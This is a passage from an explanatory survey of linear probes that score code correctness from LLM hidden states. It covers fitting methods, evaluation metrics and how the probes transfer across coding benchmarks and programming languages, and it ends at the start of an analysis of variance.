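# How well linear probes for code correctness carry over to new tasks, benchmarks and programming languages

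## What a code correctness probe is and what it is tested on

A code correctness probe is a linear function that takes a vector of internal activations from a large language model and returns a score for how likely a program is to be correct. The model already computes this vector when it reads or writes the program, so scoring takes little extra computation and doesn't require running the code. Researchers fit the function on programs whose correctness they already know. The probe may not work on other tasks, benchmarks or programming languages, and most of its practical uses depend on whether it does.

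Such a score is needed because a model can easily write many programs for one task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented OpenAI's early Codex models. One of them, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems when given one attempt at each. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them. To find the correct program, somebody has to run the candidates through unit tests, which call a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. This takes a test suite, an environment with the right software, and computing time. Because a program written by a model may do damage, Chen and colleagues also built a sandbox to keep the candidates away from the host machine and the network.

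Klassert (2026) points out in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that tests may be incomplete or missing outside benchmarks. Even where tests exist, a score that takes little compute could help decide which candidates to test. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) have this more modest role in mind in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, where the score selects candidates for the more compute-intensive check but does not replace it.

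### Hidden states, layers and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then transforms the result. The vector keeps the same length throughout. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

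A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. A model with 32 layers that reads a program of 200 tokens produces 6,400 of them, so a researcher has to choose which to probe. In the models discussed here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can draw on the task and the whole program. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, use the last token, as did earlier work on representation engineering, the method they adapt to code. They choose the layer by testing each one on held-out programs.

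A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own fixed weight and adds the products. As a simplified example, suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A program with the state (3, 1) would score 5, and one with the state (1, 4) would score −2. The weights form a vector called the correctness direction, and the score measures how far a program's state lies along it. Fitting the probe means finding these weights from labelled programs, without changing the language model.

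Researchers also train neural networks and decision trees on hidden states, as Klassert does. A linear probe has the advantage that it can do very little by itself. If a weighted sum separates correct from incorrect programs, the separation was already present in the model's vectors in a simple form. The direction may still not represent correctness, because anything that correlates with correctness in the labelled programs, such as an easy task or a short solution, can produce the same separation. Testing the probe on different programs is one way to check for this. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not give.

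### Correct means "passes the tests"

Nearly all of these studies count a program as correct if it passes all of the benchmark's tests for the task. Comparing its text with a reference solution is unreliable because very different programs can behave identically. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. A proof of correctness for every input would be the ideal label, but no general tool can produce one for arbitrary problems.

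A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs that nobody thought to test. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order, but it passed because the output happened to be correct on the benchmark's inputs. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates further inputs automatically, and used it to raise the average number of tests per problem in the HumanEval benchmark from 9.6 to 764. The largest drop in measured pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Liu and colleagues also found that some of the benchmark's reference solutions were faulty.

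A flawed program that passes the tests is wrongly labelled correct. During fitting, this label pulls the probe's direction towards whatever weak tests let pass, and during evaluation it counts against a probe that rightly gives the program a low score. Liu and colleagues also note that many task descriptions are vague, so a program that follows a reasonable reading may still fail and be labelled incorrect. Since some benchmarks test more strictly than others, "correct" means something slightly different in each, and part of any loss in moving a probe between benchmarks may come from the labels.

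### Four benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, consists of 164 Python problems. They report an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description, and the model writes the body. The hardest problems resemble simple interview questions. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the models train on public code repositories, which already contained solutions to many existing problems.

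MBPP+ is based on MBPP ("Mostly Basic Programming Problems"), a set of 974 short Python tasks for beginners. Each MBPP task has three tests, according to the summary in *daVinci-LLM* (2026). MBPP+, also from EvalPlus, has 378 tasks, and *DolphCoder* (2024) reports a 35-fold increase in tests. Its tasks are close in difficulty to HumanEval's, so moving a probe between the two benchmarks is only a small change.

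BigCodeBench is closer to everyday programming. Its 1,140 tasks require calls to more than 100 Python libraries, often several in one program. Klassert reports that 63% of the tasks use a library for computation, such as pandas or numpy, and 31% use one for plotting. A solution can fail because the model gets a library function's behavior wrong, which rarely happens in HumanEval. The tasks come in two wordings, a detailed description with examples and a brief instruction like one a developer might type. Models score 8.5% lower on average with the brief wording.

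*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects competition problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It had 511 problems by May 2024, with about 17 tests each, and has grown since (Klassert uses 1,055). The problems call for algorithms and need no outside libraries. Each has a release date, so researchers can limit an evaluation to problems published after a model's training data ends. The scores of DeepSeek's model dropped sharply on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, which suggests that it had seen the older ones in training. Probe studies do not always use the dates this way. Klassert wanted many varied programs more than a clean ranking of models, so the study used models newer than the problems, and Klassert acknowledges that they may have seen the problems in training. A probe trained on such problems might partly detect the model's familiarity with a solution.

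The labels in LiveCodeBench also come from mixed sources. AtCoder publishes its hidden tests, but LeetCode does not. So for the 235 of the 511 problems that come from LeetCode, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs. They added some known failing cases for the more recent problems.

### Truth directions in natural language

The search for a correctness direction in code follows earlier work on true and false sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA-2 models as they processed simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country or that one number is larger than another. In the larger models, the hidden states for true and false statements formed separate groups along a line. Probes fitted only on number comparisons transferred to statements about the meaning of Spanish words, which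 they classified with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

The same experiments turned up failures. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements with a "not" in them. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the two directions were opposite, though they agreed in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction can mix truth with something correlated with it, such as the close association of "Beijing" with "China", which correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Fitting probes on statements together with their opposites helped. To check whether their probes had only detected likely text, they also fitted probes on neutral sentences with a probable or an improbable last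 word. These probes did worse than chance on sets of statements where the true version tends to be less probable.

It is less clear why such a direction should exist. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one explanation, based on a one-layer toy model. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false statements near false ones, then telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. For the same explanation to apply to code, correct functions would have to tend to appear near other correct functions in the training text, and buggy ones near buggy ones.

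Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of transfer in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answer questions freely, and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The ten datasets ranged from trivia to arithmetic and film reviews. Probes did well on the dataset they were trained on. On trivia questions, a probe for Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score computed from the model's output probabilities. AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

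Most of the probes still scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but this is weak evidence for a general truth direction. Orgad and colleagues found that the probes did only slightly better than the model's output probabilities, which need no fitting. Their measure was also generous, because it gave credit to probes that ranked wrong answers above correct ones on the new dataset. The remaining transfer was mostly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several "skill-specific" encodings of truth and no universal one.

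The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Marks and Tegmark used short statements that the models almost certainly got right, and varied topic and grammar, while Orgad and colleagues used the models' own answers, including mistakes, and varied the task. Tests of code probes mostly resemble the second study. Whether a contest problem and a pandas task require similar skills from a model is still an open question. The comparison with output probabilities applies directly to code, because a transferred probe that beats chance may still add nothing to what the model's output already provides.

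### The cheap rivals

The oldest of these output-based scores is token likelihood. A model gives each token a probability as it writes a program, and the score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Dividing by the length matters because Chen and colleagues found that picking the candidate with the highest sum could be slightly worse than picking at random. Picking by the average raised the share of problems solved by Codex-S from 37.7% to 44.5%, whereas picking a correct candidate whenever there was one would have solved 77.5%.

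Ribeiro and Devanbu use a HumanEval task to show how likelihood can favor a wrong program. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. Positions count from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. One candidate program returns 12, but the other uses the odd positions and returns 1. CodeLlama 7B gave the wrong program the higher probability, perhaps because that program uses a plain loop, which is the more usual way to write such a function.

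A second competing method, stated confidence, has the model rate its certainty about a program in words, on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". Ribeiro and Devanbu convert the steps to numbers between −1 and 1 and weight them by the probability the model assigns to the words of the rating. This score also failed in the odd-numbers example.

The third method shows the model the task and the program and asks it one question, whether the program is correct. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" (or to "True", in some versions). This output confidence is the closest alternative to a probe, because both can come from the same pass through the model. It needs no labelled programs, so it has no fitted weights that could fail to carry over.

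The yes-or-no question gives probes a second possible target. Program correctness is whether the program passes its tests. Verdict correctness, as Campos and colleagues define it, is whether the model's answer agrees with the tests. A probe for one target may not work for the other. For example, if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 for a broken program, its verdict is "No", which is correct even though the program is not. The score for program correctness is then 0.1, and the score for verdict correctness is about 0.9.

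### Benchmark shift and language shift

The mildest test of transfer fits a probe on some of a benchmark's tasks and tests it on the others. Campos and colleagues run two harder tests. Under benchmark shift, they fit a probe on one benchmark and test it on another, for example fitting it on programs for LiveCodeBench's contest problems and testing it on programs for BigCodeBench's library tasks. Under language shift, they fit a probe on Python solutions and test it on solutions in C++ or Java.

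Language shift is a cleaner experiment than benchmark shift. Campos and colleagues use the same problems in all three languages and split them once into a fitting part and a test part, so a probe is never tested in Java on a problem it was fitted on in Python. Benchmark shift changes the kind of task, the test suites behind the labels and the prompts all at once. LiveCodeBench's prompts include sample inputs and outputs, while BigCodeBench's brief wording omits them. Klassert wrote a third wording for BigCodeBench that restores the examples in LiveCodeBench's format, to see how much of the difference came from the prompt.

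## How a correctness direction is fitted, read and scored

The steps for fitting and using a linear probe are the same whichever benchmark or language the programs come from. A researcher collects correct and incorrect programs, puts each one in a prompt, and runs the language model on each prompt once. They save a hidden state from every layer, compute a direction for each layer, and choose one layer using additional labelled programs. They then use that layer's direction to score new programs.

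Most of these steps allow several reasonable choices. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested 576 combinations of method, prompt, read-out position, data and model in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, a follow-up to the study by Ribeiro and Devanbu. A single accuracy figure for "the probe" describes only one such combination.

### The programs

Small-scale studies usually start from contrast pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. Both programs come after the same task description, so subtracting the hidden state for one program from that for the other should cancel much of what the model represents about the task.

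Ribeiro and Devanbu used the benchmarks' reference solutions as correct programs and other models' failed attempts as incorrect ones. For HumanEval, they sampled ten attempts per task from each of three small models and kept the 151 tasks with at least three failures. For BigCodeBench, they took existing solutions by Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept the 457 tasks (of 1,140) that all three models failed. The BigCodeBench set is therefore skewed towards hard tasks. In both sets, the correct and incorrect programs have different authors, so they can differ in algorithm, variable names and layout as well as in correctness.

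### Framing

The framing is the prompt around the task and the program. Ribeiro and colleagues compare three framings. The neutral framing adds nothing to the task and the program. The concept framing also asks the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The amount of correctness in the code is", which the model never completes. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of template, which stops the model just before it would have to give a judgement.

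The function framing consists of an instruction to write either a correct or an incorrect implementation, followed by the program as if it were the model's response. During fitting, each program is paired with the instruction that matches its label. Using these prompts in a test would leak the label, because the hidden state also reflects the instruction and a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the word "incorrect", whatever the code does. In practice, nobody would know which instruction to attach to a new program. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the function framing only for fitting and test the resulting directions with the other two framings. The direction may still partly represent the instruction, and that part would not help when the prompt has no such instruction.

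The fitting and test framings don't have to match. Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted their directions with the neutral framing and tested them with the concept framing. If the extra sentences moved every hidden state by the same vector, every score would change by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. A mismatch does harm only if the new framing changes how the states of correct and incorrect programs differ.

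### Read-out position

One pass through the model produces all the hidden states without generating any text. Zou and colleagues suggest reading the state at either the last token of the prompt or the tokens that name the concept, such as "truthfulness", and use the last token by default. For code, Ribeiro and colleagues compare the last token's state with the average state over all the tokens of the response. The average includes states from early lines, which cannot reflect the lines that come after them. Which option works better depends on the benchmark.

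Activations read at a badly chosen token position can mainly reflect something irrelevant. Marks and Tegmark normally read activations at the full stop that ends a statement. When they read them at the last word instead, the main axis of variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. The concept framing avoids this problem at the last token because every prompt ends with the same word.

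The token position also affects how much a misleading prompt lowers the probe's accuracy. Zou and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat models to compare scenarios by happiness, and added a sentence to the prompt that suggested an answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 71.7% at the last token, but only from 78.6% to 76.9% at the word "happiness", which comes earlier in the template.

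### Three ways to compute the direction

For a given layer, let h(x) be the hidden state of program x. The mean difference is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the correct programs and μ⁻ that of the incorrect ones. If every task supplies one program of each kind, v is also the average of the pair differences dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻). It always points from incorrect to correct.

LAT, or Linear Artificial Tomography, is the method of Zou and colleagues. It starts from the same pair differences but looks for the axis along which they vary most, known as the first principal component. This is the vector u of length one that maximises

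Σᵢ (u · dᵢ)²

Ribeiro and Devanbu first centre the differences by subtracting their average from each. Since u and −u give the same sum, the method finds an axis but does not determine which end means "correct". They use labelled programs to choose the sign, reversing it if most correct programs have low projections. In the original version for concepts, Zou and colleagues paired texts at random and needed labels only to choose the sign and the layer. The version for code needs labels from the start to identify which programs passed.

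Logistic regression finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h(x) + b)))

is close to 1 for correct programs and close to 0 for incorrect ones. With yᵢ = 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, it minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

usually with a penalty on large weights. The correctness direction is w.

Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which logistic regression finds the wrong direction even though no other feature in the data correlates with truth. Suppose a second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. The second feature then disturbs the projection onto the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to compensate, which the mean difference does not do. The tilt improves predictions on similar data, but w no longer points along truth.

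They also offer a corrected mean difference, which scores a state by v · Σ⁻¹h(x), where v is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their own class average. They recommend it only for new data from the same distribution as the fitting data. This is a serious restriction for a probe that has to work on another benchmark, because the correction depends on how other features varied in the fitting programs.

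*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tests a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary where the gap between the two classes is widest. It calls this method and the mean difference "geometry-oriented" and treats logistic regression as purely statistical. The distinction is small when there is little data because, as Marks and Tegmark note, logistic regression converges to the same widest-gap boundary whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes completely.

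*How well do truth probes generalise?* lists another variant, which subtracts each question's average hidden state from the hidden states of all its answers before fitting. For code, this would remove what a task's programs have in common. The subtraction can change the fitted direction, but for a given direction it doesn't change how one task's candidates rank at test time, since they all lose the same vector.

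### An example with three pairs

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for program length, and three contrast pairs gave the differences

(1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0).

In each of the three pairs, the correct program scores 1 higher on correctness. It is longer in one pair, shorter in another, and equally long in the third. The length differences cancel out, so the mean difference is (1, 0), and this direction ranks all three pairs correctly. Logistic regression would also find the correctness axis here if each task's average were subtracted first.

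LAT picks the axis with the largest sum of squares. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 along the correctness axis and 9 + 9 + 0 = 18 along the length axis. No slanted axis has a larger sum than length, because the products of the two coordinates (3, −3 and 0) add up to zero. The first principal component is therefore the length axis, (0, 1). This direction gets one pair right, gets one wrong and ties on the third. Reversing its sign only swaps the right pair and the wrong one.

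Centring doesn't help, because subtracting the average, (1, 0), leaves (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0), where only length varies. Randomising the order within pairs doesn't help either. Swapping the two programs turns (1, 3) into (−1, −3), but the squares and products stay the same, so the sums of squares are still 3 and 18. Doing both can tilt the axis in such a small sample. If we swap the programs in the first pair and then centre, the axis becomes about (0.42, 0.91), which is still mostly length and still gets the second pair wrong. With many randomly ordered pairs, the average is close to zero, so centring changes very little.

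Centring is more harmful when every difference is taken as correct minus incorrect, because it then removes the mean difference between correct and incorrect code. Suppose the differences are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), where the first coordinate is correctness and the second is length. Without centring, LAT returns the correctness direction, because the squared values sum to 27 for correctness and 2 for length. With centring it returns length, because only length still varies. Randomising the order of subtraction prevents this when there are many pairs, as does alternating the sign of successive differences, which Zou and colleagues do in one version of the method. Both keep the average difference near zero.

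The mean difference can give too much weight to properties other than correctness. If correct programs tended to be longer, the differences in (correctness, length) might be (1, 5), (1, −1) and (1, 2). Their average is (1, 2), which gives length twice the weight of correctness and ranks the incorrect program in the second pair above the correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the choice between LAT and the mean difference as a trade-off. LAT can lose correctness altogether if something else varies more, while the mean difference keeps it but mixes in whatever else systematically separates the two classes.

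### Few pairs, thousands of dimensions

Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted their HumanEval directions on 15 pairs and their BigCodeBench directions on 46. So few pairs can be enough to fit a vector of several thousand numbers, because the mean difference only averages each coordinate separately, and the errors in the coordinates can largely cancel when the score adds them up.

In an idealised calculation, a direction estimated from only 15 pairs can be far from the true one and still rank almost every new pair correctly. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. In each coordinate, the correct program's value is higher than the incorrect program's by 0.125 on average, and the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other coordinates. With 15 pairs, the typical error in each coordinate of the mean difference is 1/√15, or about 0.26, which is about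 twice the true value. The estimated direction is then roughly 64 degrees away from the true one. For a new pair, the expected gap between the two scores (before dividing by the length of v) is 4,096 × 0.125² = 64, with a standard deviation of about 18.5, so the correct program would score higher more than 99.9% of the time.

In real hidden states, a few strong features can affect many coordinates together. Suppose we add one direction for length, along which the two members of a pair typically differ by 20, with either sign. Averaged over 15 pairs, these differences don't cancel exactly and leave an error of about 20/√15, or 5. When a new pair also differs in length by 20, the error changes the gap between its scores by about 5 × 20 = 100, which is more than the 64 that correctness contributes. The sign of the error depends on which 15 tasks the researcher drew, so another draw can give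 a much better or worse probe.

Zou and colleagues recommend fitting LAT on between 5 and 128 pairs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, directions fitted on 50 exam questions had an average accuracy of 56.8% across three LLaMA-2-Chat models. Directions fitted on five model-written examples, with five more used to choose the sign and the layer, averaged 60.6%. But the researchers warn that on other question sets, a small fraction of runs may do much worse than average when the few examples happen to share a superficial feature that dominates the first component.

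Logistic regression has a different problem with so little data. It can almost always separate thirty hidden states in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on the programs used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the direction represents correctness.

### Scoring a program and measuring success

Ribeiro and colleagues score a program x at a given layer by

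s(x) = σ × (h(x) · v) / ‖v‖

where v is the direction for that layer, ‖v‖ is its length, and σ is the sign, either +1 or −1. For LAT, the majority rule sets σ. For the mean difference σ is always +1, because v already points towards the correct programs. The same formula works for logistic regression with w in place of v and σ = +1. Dividing by the length puts the scores on a common scale but has no effect on the ranking.

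Ribeiro and Devanbu use the score to compare candidate programs. The score has no natural zero, so accepting or rejecting a single program also requires a threshold. If a new benchmark shifted all the scores by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same but the old threshold would no longer work.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of same-task pairs in which the correct program scores higher than the incorrect one, so guessing gives 50%. Selection accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of tasks in which the correct program scores highest. Each task has one correct and three incorrect candidates, so guessing gives 25%. On such tasks, a probe with 80% pairwise accuracy can have a selection accuracy anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 40% if exactly one incorrect program outscores the correct one in 60% of tasks, and 80% if all three do in 20% of tasks, with no errors in the remaining tasks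 in either case.

Pooled AUROC is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect program in the test set, whether or not they are for the same task, in which the correct one scores higher. Ties count as half. With 100 tasks, each with one correct and three incorrect candidates, there are 100 × 300 = 30,000 pairs, of which only 300 are within a task. Suppose the correct program scores 5 on one task against 4, 3 and 2 for the incorrect ones, and 1 on another task against 0, −1 and −2. Selection accuracy and pairwise accuracy are both 100%, but pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the correct program that scores 1 is below three incorrect programs from the other task. Pooled AUROC can also overstate how well a probe ranks programs within a task. If tasks differ in how many of their candidates pass, a probe can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to programs for easy tasks. Within-problem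 AUROC excludes this effect because it only compares programs for the same task.

### Choosing the layer and keeping the test fair

All programs for a problem have to be in the same set, either fitting or testing. Otherwise a reference solution used for fitting might reappear in the test, or the probe might recognise a problem on which nearly all attempts fail. Ribeiro and Devanbu split each benchmark by task, with 10% of the tasks for fitting, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and repeated this ten times with different tasks in each set.

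Ribeiro and colleagues choose the layer with the highest pairwise accuracy on the validation tasks, or the deepest of these layers if several tie. They then measure selection accuracy on the test tasks. They also report the accuracy of the layer that does best on the test tasks. This figure is an upper bound, because finding that layer requires the labels that the probe is supposed to predict.

Whether a probe appears to transfer can depend on how its layer is chosen. When Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted LAT directions for CodeLlama on MBPP+ and tested them on BigCodeBench, selection accuracy was 25.8% at the layer chosen on MBPP+, about what guessing would give, and 48.2% at the layer that scored best on BigCodeBench. Picking the best of some thirty layers raises accuracy a little by chance, but hardly by that much on 367 test tasks. Some layer probably had a usable direction, but the MBPP+ validation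 programs gave no way to find it. A few labelled programs from BigCodeBench might have been enough to find it, but the test would then no longer show how well a probe works without labels from the new benchmark.

For Mistral on BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and Devanbu report a standard deviation over repeated splits of 10.6 points when they fitted the direction on BigCodeBench itself and 0.8 points when they fitted it on MBPP+. They suggest that the MBPP+ directions capture more general features. But for MBPP+ they averaged the accuracy of four separately fitted directions before they calculated the standard deviation, which hides much of the variation from one small fitting set to another. The accuracy of a single direction fitted on 24 MBPP+ pairs should therefore have a standard deviation above 0.8 points.

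## Directions fitted on a few dozen labelled programs

In April 2026, Ribeiro and Devanbu, with Claudio Spiess and Sarah Nadi, presented a study at the International Conference on Software Engineering. They tested whether a LAT direction fitted on only 5 to 46 contrast pairs could find the one correct program among four candidates, and whether it still worked when the pairs came from another source. Fitting the directions and choosing a layer took 3.75 seconds on average, so most of the effort in building such a probe goes into getting the labelled programs.

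The experiments used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Mistral-7B-Instruct is general-purpose, while Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama specialise in code. The candidates for each task were the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other models.

The fitting pairs came from the test benchmark itself, from MBPP+ or from a synthetic set. For the first source, Ribeiro and Devanbu used 15 HumanEval tasks and tested on 121 others, and used 46 BigCodeBench tasks and tested on 367 others. For MBPP+, they paired reference solutions with failed attempts by GPT-4, which gave 97 usable tasks. They fitted each direction on 24 of these and chose the layer on another 24. For the synthetic set, they had Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct write 20 programming tasks, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They fitted each direction on five of these tasks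 and chose the layer on another five.

MBPP+ is close to HumanEval in solution length as well as difficulty. Its reference solutions average 121 characters, compared with 181 in HumanEval and 426 in BigCodeBench.

### One correct program among four

The table gives selection accuracy in percent. The layer is always chosen using validation programs from the same source as the pairs used to fit the direction, so the results in the MBPP+ and synthetic columns use no labels from the test benchmark.

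| Model | BigCodeBench, fitted on itself | BigCodeBench, from MBPP+ | BigCodeBench, from synthetic | HumanEval, fitted on itself | HumanEval, from MBPP+ | HumanEval, from synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 51.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen | 54.4 | 40.2 | 12.2 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 63.0 |
| CodeLlama | 50.3 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
| OpenCoder | 56.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 47.8 |
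| Average | 53.0 | 35.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 43.6 |

Ribeiro and Devanbu also measured random selection, which found the correct program in 27.5% of tasks on BigCodeBench and about 30% on HumanEval. The expected value is 25% on both. Random selection typically misses this value by 2.3 points over 367 BigCodeBench tasks and by 3.9 points over 121 HumanEval tasks, so chance can explain both results.

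When the pairs came from the test benchmark, LAT did significantly better for all four models than random selection, token likelihood, stated confidence and output confidence (here the probability of "True"). On BigCodeBench, its lead over the strongest of these alternatives was 13.3 to 28.8 points. On HumanEval, Ribeiro and Devanbu report leads of 8.7 to 26.2 points, but their figures for Qwen and OpenCoder use the synthetic directions, which happened to do best on the test tasks. With directions fitted on HumanEval itself, the leads are 7.5 to 23.9 points.

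The transferred directions did much worse against these alternatives. Only 4 of the 16 transferred results in the table are significantly better than all the alternatives: Mistral on BigCodeBench from either source, and Qwen and OpenCoder on HumanEval from synthetic tasks. For example, Qwen's MBPP+ direction gave a correct choice in 40.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, while asking Qwen "True or False", which requires no fitting, gave one in 41.1%.

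Asking the model isn't a reliable fallback either, because how well output confidence works can change completely from one benchmark to another. The same question to the same model gave 6.7% on HumanEval, far below chance.

Token likelihood was even worse on BigCodeBench, at 5% to 6% for all four models, compared with 21% to 37% on HumanEval. This may be because large language models wrote all the incorrect candidates on BigCodeBench, and another language model probably assigns their code a higher likelihood than it assigns the benchmark's reference solutions. Ribeiro and Devanbu connect the gap with BigCodeBench's difficulty, but that explanation is less likely because difficulty alone should bring a score down towards 25%, not far below it.

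If so, a direction fitted on BigCodeBench could partly detect authorship and still get a high accuracy there. Authorship can't distinguish the programs in the synthetic pairs, because one Llama model wrote both, and directions fitted on those pairs transfer worst to BigCodeBench. The MBPP+ pairs do differ in authorship, since each combines a reference solution with an attempt by GPT-4. Yet directions fitted on them transfer well for only some of the models, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. The synthetic tasks also differ from BigCodeBench in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much authorship contributes.

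### What accuracy below chance means

Scoring programs with Qwen's synthetic direction identified the correct one in only 12.2% of BigCodeBench tasks, while a direction unrelated to correctness would do so in about 25%. The difference is more than five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The scores must be related to correctness with the wrong sign, meaning that incorrect programs tend to score higher.

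LAT sets the sign of a direction from labelled pairs, which here were synthetic, and the sign may well have been right for those pairs. Directions fitted in the same way on the same synthetic tasks reached 63.0% on HumanEval, Qwen's best result in the experiment. Reversing the sign to improve the BigCodeBench result would therefore make the HumanEval result much worse.

This pattern can arise when a direction mostly reflects some other property, such as length or style, that goes with correctness on one benchmark and with failure on the other. For example, a direction that gives shorter programs higher scores would do well on a benchmark where the failed attempts are long, and badly on one where they are short because they leave out a step.

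Reversing the sign is also a less reliable fix with four candidates than with two. With two, it would turn an accuracy of 12% into 88%, but with four, the reversed direction picks the correct program only where the original direction ranked it last. If the correct program came second, third and last equally often in the 87.8% of tasks where it wasn't ranked first, the reversed direction would pick it in about 29% of all tasks. The true figure could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the selection accuracy alone. A user without labels from the new benchmark also can't tell that the sign is wrong.

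### How much of the loss comes from the layer

Part of the loss in transfer comes from the choice of layer, as it did for CodeLlama's MBPP+ directions on BigCodeBench. At the layer that does best on the test tasks, the four models' average accuracy on HumanEval is 57.7% for directions fitted on HumanEval, 56.5% for those from MBPP+ and 54.0% for those from synthetic tasks, so the source of the pairs hardly matters on HumanEval. On BigCodeBench the corresponding averages are 57.5%, 51.9% and 42.8%. The remaining difference is about half as large as in the table.

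All of these figures are upper bounds, so the sources can still be compared. Fitting on the small sets often produced a direction that worked on HumanEval at some layer, but validation on programs from MBPP+ or the synthetic set did not identify that layer.

The synthetic set has only five validation pairs, so a layer with no useful direction has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. In a model with 32 layers, one useless layer would on average get a perfect score by chance, and the score would not distinguish it from a layer with a useful direction.

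### A sweep of 576 configurations

All these results use LAT and the last token, with the neutral framing for fitting and the concept framing for testing. The follow-up by Ribeiro and colleagues keeps the four models and the two test benchmarks and varies the rest. They combine two methods (LAT and the mean difference), two read-out positions, three framings for fitting and two for testing, which makes 24 configurations. With three fitting sources, two test benchmarks and four models, there are 576 combinations in total.

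The average accuracy over all models and configurations again depends on the fitting source. On BigCodeBench it is 52% for directions fitted on BigCodeBench, 35% for those fitted on MBPP+ and 22% for those fitted on the synthetic tasks. On HumanEval the figures are 50%, 43% and 42%. A user who picked a configuration at random could therefore expect to lose 17 points on BigCodeBench and 7 on HumanEval by using a direction from MBPP+.

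Ribeiro and colleagues describe the 22% average as chance level, but individual synthetic results on BigCodeBench range from below 10% to above 30%. Qwen is again the clearest case. When the concept framing is used for both fitting and testing, its synthetic directions reach between 62% and 64% on HumanEval and between 12% and 15% on BigCodeBench, for every method and read-out position. The reversal in the first study was therefore not specific to LAT or to the last token.

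Campos and colleagues found almost no such loss for LAT on BigCodeBench when they used the original prompt with two larger models. Pooled AUROC was 0.58 and 0.62 after fitting on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 after fitting on BigCodeBench itself. Even the scores without transfer were close to the chance level of 0.5, which left little room for a loss.

### Which choices matter

Ribeiro and colleagues use an analysis of variance to find out which choices affect accuracy most. The method divides the variance in accuracy across all configurations among the factors that changed. A factor's share, η², is its sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. If accuracy depended only on the model, the model's share would be 100%.

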